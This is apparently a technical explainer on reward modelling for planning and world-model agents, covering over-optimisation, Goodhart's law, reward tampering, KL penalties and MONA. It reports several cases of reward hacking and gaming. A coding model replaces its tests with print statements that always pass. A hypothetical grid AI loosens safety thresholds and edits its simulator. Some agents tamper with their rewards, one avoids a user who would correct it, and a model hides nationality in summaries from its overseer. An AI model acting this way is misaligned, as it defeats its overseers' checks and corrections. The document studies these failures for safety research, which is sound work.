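A specialised judge thus came fairly close to a person on the drawer task but fell well short on the toy task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, hardly helped with the toy. The general models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In separate simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This looks like the opposite of the 3D arena result. The results may differ because the held-out videos came from the same simulated tasks the robots later practised, while the sketched clips in the arena covered different states from those the agent later visited.

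The arm learned from videos of real attempts and did not plan with a world model, so these results don't include the errors that a judge would make on imagined video. Researchers are already combining judges with world models. GPT-4o judged imagined attempts in *World-Gymnast*, and *VLAW* (2026) describes a robot policy that practises inside a world model, where the reward for each attempt records only success or failure.

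A reward of that kind covers less than the human labels in ReQueST and DROPJ did. It records whether the robot finished the task, and even the five-point scale that Lee and colleagues used grades only the final state. A robot that knocks a glass off the counter before putting the mug in the sink could still get the top score. Developers therefore can't use these scores to judge whether a vision-language model would label safety accurately enough to stay below the 15% error rate at which DROPJ collapsed.

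## What happens when a planner searches hard against an imperfect reward model?

As a planner compares more plans, the top-scoring plan's score keeps rising, but its true quality rises more slowly and may eventually fall. This over-optimisation occurs even if the reward model is right on average, because a plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it is overrated.

### Why the winning plan is overrated

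Suppose a planner compares 128 plans, as the apple-eating agent did. Each plan has a true quality $V$, and the reward model makes an error $X$, so the score is $U = V + X$. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the error averages zero for a plan picked at random.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 128 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.59, so the winning score averages 2.59 × 1.41, or about 3.7. Quality and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winning plan's quality therefore averages only about 1.8, compared with about 2.6 if the scoring were perfect.

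Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. When both means are zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error's standard deviation fell to 0.5, the winner would be worth 80% of its score, or about 2.3.

Under these assumptions, more search never hurts. It finds better plans, although their scores overstate their value. The best of 10,000 plans, for example, scores about 5.4 but is worth about 2.7.

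This changes if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose this chance is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. One plan in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. The highest-scoring of 128 plans has an average score of about 20 but is worth only about 0.2. With 10,000 plans, the average top score rises to about 177, but the chosen plan is worth only about 0.03. The extra search makes the result worse because the winner is now the plan with the largest error.

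Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average true quality of all options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, this average falls back to that of a random choice. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

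Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores that two open reward models for language gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though one was ambiguous. This result is only partly reassuring, because they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

A reward with a fixed maximum prevents the heavy-tailed failure. ReQueST limited the reward for each step to between −10 and 1. The apple-eating agent's hand-written bonus of 100 had the opposite effect because it added a rare and very large term to the reward.

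### Measurements on language models

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

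They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, much as a simple planner picks one of $n$ plans. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

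$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

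Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since with such errors more search never hurts. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where the patterns in that data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. They had seen language models do this in other experiments.

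Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional comparisons help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true quality they could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved an upper limit in a simplified setting:

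$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow. If data is the limiting factor, doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, so a developer with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need trillions.

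None of these three studies involved a planner. The reason for over-optimisation applies to any search over imperfect scores, but the studies' numbers may not hold for planners.

### How the failure looks in agents

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects earlier cases of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward models. In some games, the true and predicted scores rose together until the true score collapsed while the predicted one kept rising. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

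Planners have found similar tricks. In a 2021 experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Baohe Zhang and colleagues tuned a model-based agent to make Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move forward as fast as possible. The agent learned to cartwheel, and its scores became so high that the simulator broke. That reward was hand-written, but a planner can also exploit a reward that is mostly learned. The apple-eating agent, for example, sometimes earned its bonus just by looking away from an apple and back.

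A search over text can end in gibberish because the reward model scores the string itself, and the string doesn't have to accomplish anything first. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. The language model that wrote the ordinary responses assigned it about the same probability as a string of random tokens.

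Reaching a state that the reward model scores highly usually takes skill. A robot may have to keep its balance, open a door and pick something up. A more capable planner would therefore tend to find plans that work well but lead to the wrong outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. It carries out each step competently, but the result could be a catastrophic blackout.

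Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward of this kind does worse than one that acts at random. Designers can avoid this only by supplying an impractical amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about other outcomes, or only about outcomes in the same known group. Real reward models generalise more broadly than that, so the proof doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Marklund and colleagues say that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless.

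Researchers have observed small agents carrying out coherent wrong plans, but the claim that this would happen at large scale still rests on argument. The contrast with language models is also fading, because they now take actions too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a coding model permission to edit the tests that determined its reward. The model replaced the real checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers deliberately made this easy, but the model cheated coherently rather than producing gibberish. Whether a system fails coherently seems to depend mostly on whether it has to act in an environment to get a high score.

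### Is any reward model safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues call an imperfect reward *hackable* if improving a policy according to that reward could make it worse according to the true one. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

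For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot's policy never leaves cleaning a room to chance.

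That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 90% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans it 80% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy reward is higher for the first policy, 0.9 to 0.8, but the true reward is higher for the second, 1.8 to 0.9.

The main theorem shows that, among all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't change this result.

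The result is more encouraging when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, because there is then always at least one useful proxy that is simpler or more detailed than the true reward but still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this second theorem, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension of behaviour. A planner that compares 128 fixed plans has a finite list, but the theorem doesn't show how to find a safe proxy, and a trained reward model is unlikely to be one by chance.

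The definition is also very strict because it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even about a policy the agent would never find. A hackable reward may therefore work well in practice, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking has usually been avoidable so far. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before deployment. This is practical for an agent like Dreamer, which runs a finished policy, but harder for one like MuZero, which searches again at every step and may find a new flaw after testing.

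### Reward tampering

An agent might also interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways. The agent can change the reward function, for example by editing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. Or it can change the function's input, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug so that it appears to have arrived. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that for a general-purpose AI, the computer that stores the rewards is part of the agent's environment, although standard theory assumes that the reward mechanism lies outside it.

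Simple agents readily learn to tamper if developers give them an easy way to do it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports tampering in all 80 training runs where it was possible. In two of the settings, the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 1 in one setting and 0 in the other. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a penalty-free action that added to the agent's reward cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4.

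Language models have tampered with their reward functions much less often. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of attempts. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

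Agents without a world model have to discover tampering by chance before they can learn to repeat it. An agent with a good world model might predict the benefit in advance and tamper more efficiently. *Satisfied, Not Solving* calculated the best possible behaviour in one small setting, which was to tamper once or twice and then complete the task. A strong planner that did this would be harder to catch than an agent that tampers constantly.

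Whether a planner has a reason to tamper depends on how it scores its plans. It can predict the reward signal that it will receive, or it can predict future states and score them with its current reward function. If $\Theta_i$ is the reward function in place at time $i$ and the agent is planning at time $t$, the two totals are

$$\sum_{i>t} R(S_i; \Theta_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i>t} R(S_i; \Theta_t)$$

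A planner can raise its total reward by changing its future reward function if that future function scores the outcomes, but it gains nothing directly from the change if its current function scores them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent's route passes a user who will correct the mistake unless the agent takes a detour. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object.

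| How the agent scores plans | What the best agent does |
|---|---|
| Predicts the reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its current function, and takes into account that a new one would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function, and ignores that effect | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

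The second agent resists correction because its current reward function rewards collecting rocks, and it predicts that a corrected agent would stop collecting them. The third agent has no reason to resist correction or to change the reward function. This result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions and score states without regard to what the reward function will be.

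Agents in the Dreamer line usually use the first design and learn to predict the rewards they receive. ReQueST and DROPJ use the second and score imagined states with a separate reward model. The second design's advantage is easy to lose, though. If the planner also relies on a value function trained on received rewards, that function can learn to assign high value to tampering.

Scoring with the current reward model neither corrects a bad reward model nor prevents the agent from tampering with its input. Suppose the agent can tape a picture of a diamond over its camera. It can imagine the resulting view, and its current reward model will score that view highly. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead scoring the agent's internal belief about the world, which in a world-model agent is the latent state. A good world model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because the picture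 may come off later. But the reward model would then have to interpret the latent state correctly, and further training of the world model could change how that state encodes the world.

These conclusions come from theory and small worked examples. The closest experiment is the 3D arena with the movable blocks, where the planner used its current reward model and mostly avoided tampering. But the contractors' sketches also discouraged it from going near the blocks, so it is hard to know how much using the current reward model helped.

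### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to search less. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation of some suitable proxy can improve on the starting point even when unlimited optimisation would be catastrophic. Analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the number of candidates should grow roughly in line with the number of relevant comparisons. Most language-model developers limit the search with a KL penalty, but a planner may have no trusted original policy to stay close to.

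Another option is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models and average their scores. In the best-of-128 example, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from about 1.8 to 2.3. But models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. If half of the error variance were common to all of them, four models would reach about 2.0, and even an unlimited number would reach only about 2.1. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper on language models that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

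*Pessimistic scoring* makes better use of an ensemble by lowering the scores of plans on which the models disagree. Suppose four models score a familiar plan at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and a strange one at 6, 1, 5 and 0. The strange plan has the higher average, 3 to 2, but a planner that compares each plan's lowest score chooses the familiar one, 1.9 to 0. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that this kind of caution can succeed where ordinary scoring fails, if the training data covers the relevant behaviour well enough.

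Pessimism can make a planner reject a plan that is unusual but good. It also fails if all the models make the same mistake. Four reward models trained on DROPJ's driving clips, for example, would probably all have relied on the colours of the road and the grass. On a differently coloured track, they would likely have agreed on the wrong rewards.

Fresh human labels can correct shared mistakes. Developers optimise for a while, ask people to judge what the agent now prefers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. With $k$ rounds, the true score under reinforcement learning becomes

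$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high as with a single round. Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down at some number of rounds. Adding rounds does not change the overrating caused by ordinary random noise.

This remedy suits planners particularly well, because methods like ReQueST and MoP-RL can show people the highest-scoring plans before the agent carries them out. These labels may also be more useful than the work of Aouad and colleagues suggests, because their limit assumes that developers choose comparisons without any information about which options are better. They leave more selective methods to future research.

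But fresh labels help only if people can see what is wrong. When the robot hand moved in front of the camera, it seemed to be holding the object. People giving more labels from the same camera angle would probably have rewarded this movement again.

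## Is there an equivalent of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour?

Agents that start by imitating people have an equivalent penalty, and planners that sample their plans from a trusted policy have a weaker one. An agent that learns from scratch has no trustworthy starting point, so the same penalty would only keep it close to random behaviour.

### Why staying close costs a language model so little

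KL divergence is measured in *nats*, a unit named for the natural logarithm. If the reference model writes a particular reply once in a million times, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. If the reference model writes it half the time, the divergence is only about 0.7 nats.

The KL penalty works well for language models because the reference model can already answer most questions and seldom writes anything dangerous. Most of the improvements developers want are small shifts towards things it already does, so they incur only a small penalty. Strange outputs that the reward model scores too highly are usually rare under the reference model, so they incur a large penalty.

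A model-based agent that learns from scratch begins with random actions. The Dreamer agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* started from scratch and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. A strong penalty for departing from its initial random actions would have stopped it from learning basic skills such as chopping down a tree.

### What an agent could stay near

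Dreamer 4 has the closest counterpart to the language-model penalty. After the agent has learned to imitate recorded players, Hafner and colleagues freeze a copy of the imitation policy, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$. They then train the working copy on imagined rollouts to minimise this loss:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a_i|s_i) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a_i|s_i) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot|s_i)\big]$$

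$D^+$ contains the imagined states in which the action led to a result at least as good as the value function predicted, and $D^-$ contains the others. The first two terms make the actions in $D^-$ less likely and those in $D^+$ more likely, with equal weight on each group ($\alpha = 0.5$). The third term is the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.3$. The loss does not depend on how much better or worse than expected a result was, so an action with an implausibly high predicted return counts no more than one that is slightly better than expected.

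This penalty applies to each action separately, and small differences add up. At 20 actions a second, an hour of Minecraft has 72,000 actions, so a policy that differed from the imitator by an average of 0.01 nats per action would differ by 720 nats over the hour.

Tree search has a similar penalty built in. An AlphaZero-style search starts from a policy that suggests promising moves. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search approximately maximises estimated value minus a KL penalty for departing from those suggestions. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the weight of this penalty is $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. The penalty therefore weakens as the search runs more simulations, and 100 times as many reduce its weight to a tenth.

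AlphaZero's suggestions come from its own earlier searches, but developers can use a policy learned from human games instead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) did this in chess and Go, and the search beat the imitation policy while still playing like a human. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) kept the agent close to a fixed human policy in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. The same approach worked in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but its main limitation, according to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), is that it needs a large amount of human data.

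Some agents have a similar constraint, but use it to make learning more stable. In TD-MPC2, the planner collects the experience, while the value function estimates returns for a separate learned policy. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this mismatch leads to persistent overestimates of value, and fixed much of the problem by keeping the policy close to the planner. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this method. The reference is the agent's own past planning, so if the planner has learned to cartwheel instead of running, the constraint will keep the policy close to that behaviour.

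Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings, also commonly keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that these constraints deal with gaps in the data, whereas reward hacking comes from a faulty reward. The paper leaves open whether offline methods would also prevent reward hacking.

### How far a planner can move from its sampler

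A planner that picks the best of $n$ sampled plans stays fairly close to its sampler even without a penalty. Each plan has only $n$ chances to be drawn, so the planner can make it at most $n$ times as likely as the sampler does. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier papers treated this limit as the exact divergence, but the true divergence can be much smaller if the sampler often draws the same option twice. The proof assumes a finite number of options. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the limit also holds for continuous options, such as a robot's movements.

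For 128 plans, the limit is 4.85 − 0.99, or about 3.9 nats. It rises slowly with more search, to about 12.8 nats for a million plans.

Replanning raises the limit much faster. Beirami and colleagues show that the limits add up when a system repeatedly picks the best of $n$ continuations. A planner that chooses among 128 plans 18 times in an episode can therefore diverge from its sampler by up to about 69 nats. In principle, a divergence that large would let the planner always follow a course of action that the sampler would produce only once in $10^{30}$ episodes.

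Staying close to the sampler is also useless if the sampler itself is unsafe. The apple-eating agent drew its plans from random movement, which often leads off the edge, so its safety came from the reward model. The limit would help more if the sampler were a policy trained on careful human behaviour. If that policy proposed driving off the edge in one plan per million, a planner choosing among 128 plans would pick such a plan at most 128 times in a million.

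Many planners also shift the sampler during the search by drawing new candidates around the best earlier ones, so the limit no longer applies relative to the original sampler. Gradient-based planners adjust the plan itself in whatever direction raises its score, and they have no built-in limit.

Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find a high-scoring token sequence whose log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that always wrote this sequence would therefore have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from that model. Writing it just 1% of the time would still produce a divergence of about 13 nats, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. An explicit KL penalty would easily rule this out, but a gradient-based planner has no such penalty unless its developers add one.

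### When a small distance still allows a bad result

A KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose again that the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million times under the reference policy. A new policy could produce them once in 1,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.01 nats, and its average score would rise by at least 10, but its true quality would hardly change.

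Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the original policy. With light-tailed, independent errors, true quality can keep growing as developers weaken the penalty. The harmful policies in the heavy-tailed case are only one way to score well under a penalty, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues still conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why reward modelling has worked for language models.

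A different problem arises when the reference imitates trusted people, as in Dreamer 4. Its predictions of what those people would do are uncertain in situations its training data doesn't cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how an agent could exploit this uncertainty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Researchers have studied an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis might be that the person being imitated acts normally until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises the reward. No data from before the first snowfall can count against this hypothesis, so the imitator has to give it some weight. When snow falls, an agent can switch to maximising reward with only a limited, one-time increase in its divergence from the imitator.

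That penalty depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the reward and the new event, not on how long the agent runs afterwards. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model, which played a teacher talking to a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the policy had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the silence had begun, the original model was also likely to continue it. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent less reliably.

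A budget of 10 nats would allow the policy to always do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

The experiment did not use a planner, and Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator. But 20 nats is less than a third of what the planner with 128 candidates could use in 18 rounds.

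Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the demonstrator. Suppose three models of a careful driver give braking a probability of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, and mounting the pavement 0.3, 0.4 and 0. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, never mounts the pavement, and asks a person for help the remaining 40% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the real driver.

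*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this imitator and proved that it needs only limited help and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely when the imitator acts. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble may miss an important possibility.

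### Penalising unusual states instead of unusual actions

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The pump learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

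They therefore penalise differences in what the agent experiences. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi$ records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

$\tilde R$ is the imperfect reward, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $r$ are its spread and its correlation with the true reward under the base policy. If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty weight falls by about half. The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes visits to states that are rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL does. If a state-action pair becomes 1,000 times as common, its value in the $\chi^2$ average is about 1,000, but only about 7 in the KL average.

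Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
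| $\chi^2$ on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The usual KL penalty on actions prevented disaster in every case, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks it was practically no better than keeping the base policy. A penalty on visited states helped most in the glucose task. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one complete response, which helps explain why the simpler action penalty has worked for chatbots.

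These results use the best weight for each penalty, which developers would find harder to pick without knowing the true reward. The agents were also model-free. Occupancy is hard to calculate, so the researchers trained an extra network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's. A world-model agent could apply such a network to imagined states before acting, though the check would only be as good as the world model's predictions.

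### Limiting how far ahead the agent looks

The methods so far need a trusted policy or trusted recordings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that needs neither. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so training doesn't reinforce an early action for setting up a trick that pays off later.

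A less strict version sums the rewards over a few steps and adds the overseer's approval at the end. This closely resembles a planner's usual score, except that human approval replaces the learned value function.

In one of two experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

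In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

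The agent in the third experiment is the closest to a model-based one, because it planned using the known rules of a small grid world. Its task was to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks for double the reward, whereas with MONA it pushed in only one. Longer horizons compensated for noisy approval, but the agent cheated again when they were too long.

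*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed released data from a version with a neural network. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. But the approval used in MONA came from an ideal overseer. When Heath used a learned overseer, the best run had no cheating but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Those runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

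MONA also restricts how people can use a world model. In the loan task, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, the hidden signalling returned. They warn that letting the agent finish its plan in a simulator and approving the result gives up most of MONA's benefit. The overseer should judge whether an action seems sensible without seeing how the agent would follow it up. ReQueST's main advantage was that people could see imagined consequences, so the two methods are hard to combine without losing some of their benefits.

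MONA limits performance because the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. It would probably not have learned Move 37, an example Farquhar and colleagues give of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent the agent from cheating within a single step, for example by misleading the overseer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for people to evaluate, but not as small as a robot's individual motor commands, which would mean nothing to them. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and fixing problems was enough.

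### Would staying close keep an agent weak?

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that reward modelling works for language models only because developers optimise mildly. He expects future AI to be closer to MuZero than to today's language models, and to learn its behaviour from reward without imitating people. In his view, mild optimisation would stop such an agent from becoming capable at all.

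Byrnes's argument depends on how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. He supposes that a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before training and 0.1% after pretraining. Training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 108 nats of the improvement and the later stages for about 6. A KL penalty that allows only small changes therefore leaves most of the ability intact, and Byrnes thinks it even protects the model from getting worse. An agent that starts from random behaviour would have to gain nearly all of its ability through reinforcement learning.

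The argument is convincing for agents that learn from scratch, but it doesn't apply to all model-based agents. Dreamer 4 had a fairly competent policy when its reinforcement learning began. Training in imagination with the penalty made it succeed more often and reach its goals faster. The chess and Go programs kept close to human play also became stronger than the policies they imitated. Many robots now learn first from human demonstrations, so they too have a natural reference policy.

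Byrnes's prediction is about agents that don't imitate at all, so these examples don't refute it. They also don't show that an agent could far surpass people while staying close to human behaviour. Dreamer 4, for example, was far worse than experienced players at finding diamonds. Cohen and colleagues accept that even their safer form of the penalty could limit a superhuman system, because it discourages behaviour that no person would show. Developers who want an agent to do much better than its demonstrators may have to weaken the penalty, which would also give the agent more room to exploit errors in its reward model.

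## What goes wrong when the world model itself is inaccurate?

An agent with an inaccurate world model can choose a bad plan even if its reward is correct. A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result, and some plans rank highly only because the world model mispredicts their results. Researchers call this failure *model exploitation*. It also affects agents that train in imagined rollouts, since training reinforces whatever scores well there.

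Chatbots mostly avoid this problem because the effect of adding a token to a response is certain. Techniques refined on chatbots therefore do little about model exploitation, and most of the remedies come from model-based reinforcement learning.

### Why a correct reward is not enough

Suppose the small wheeled robot has the correct reward, 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. The route around the table takes ten steps and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, has a return of 0.39. A straight line through the table would take six steps. The robot has never driven into a table leg, and its world model predicts that the robot would roll straight through, for a return of $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The planner picks the straight line, and the robot pushes against the table and gets a real return of 0.

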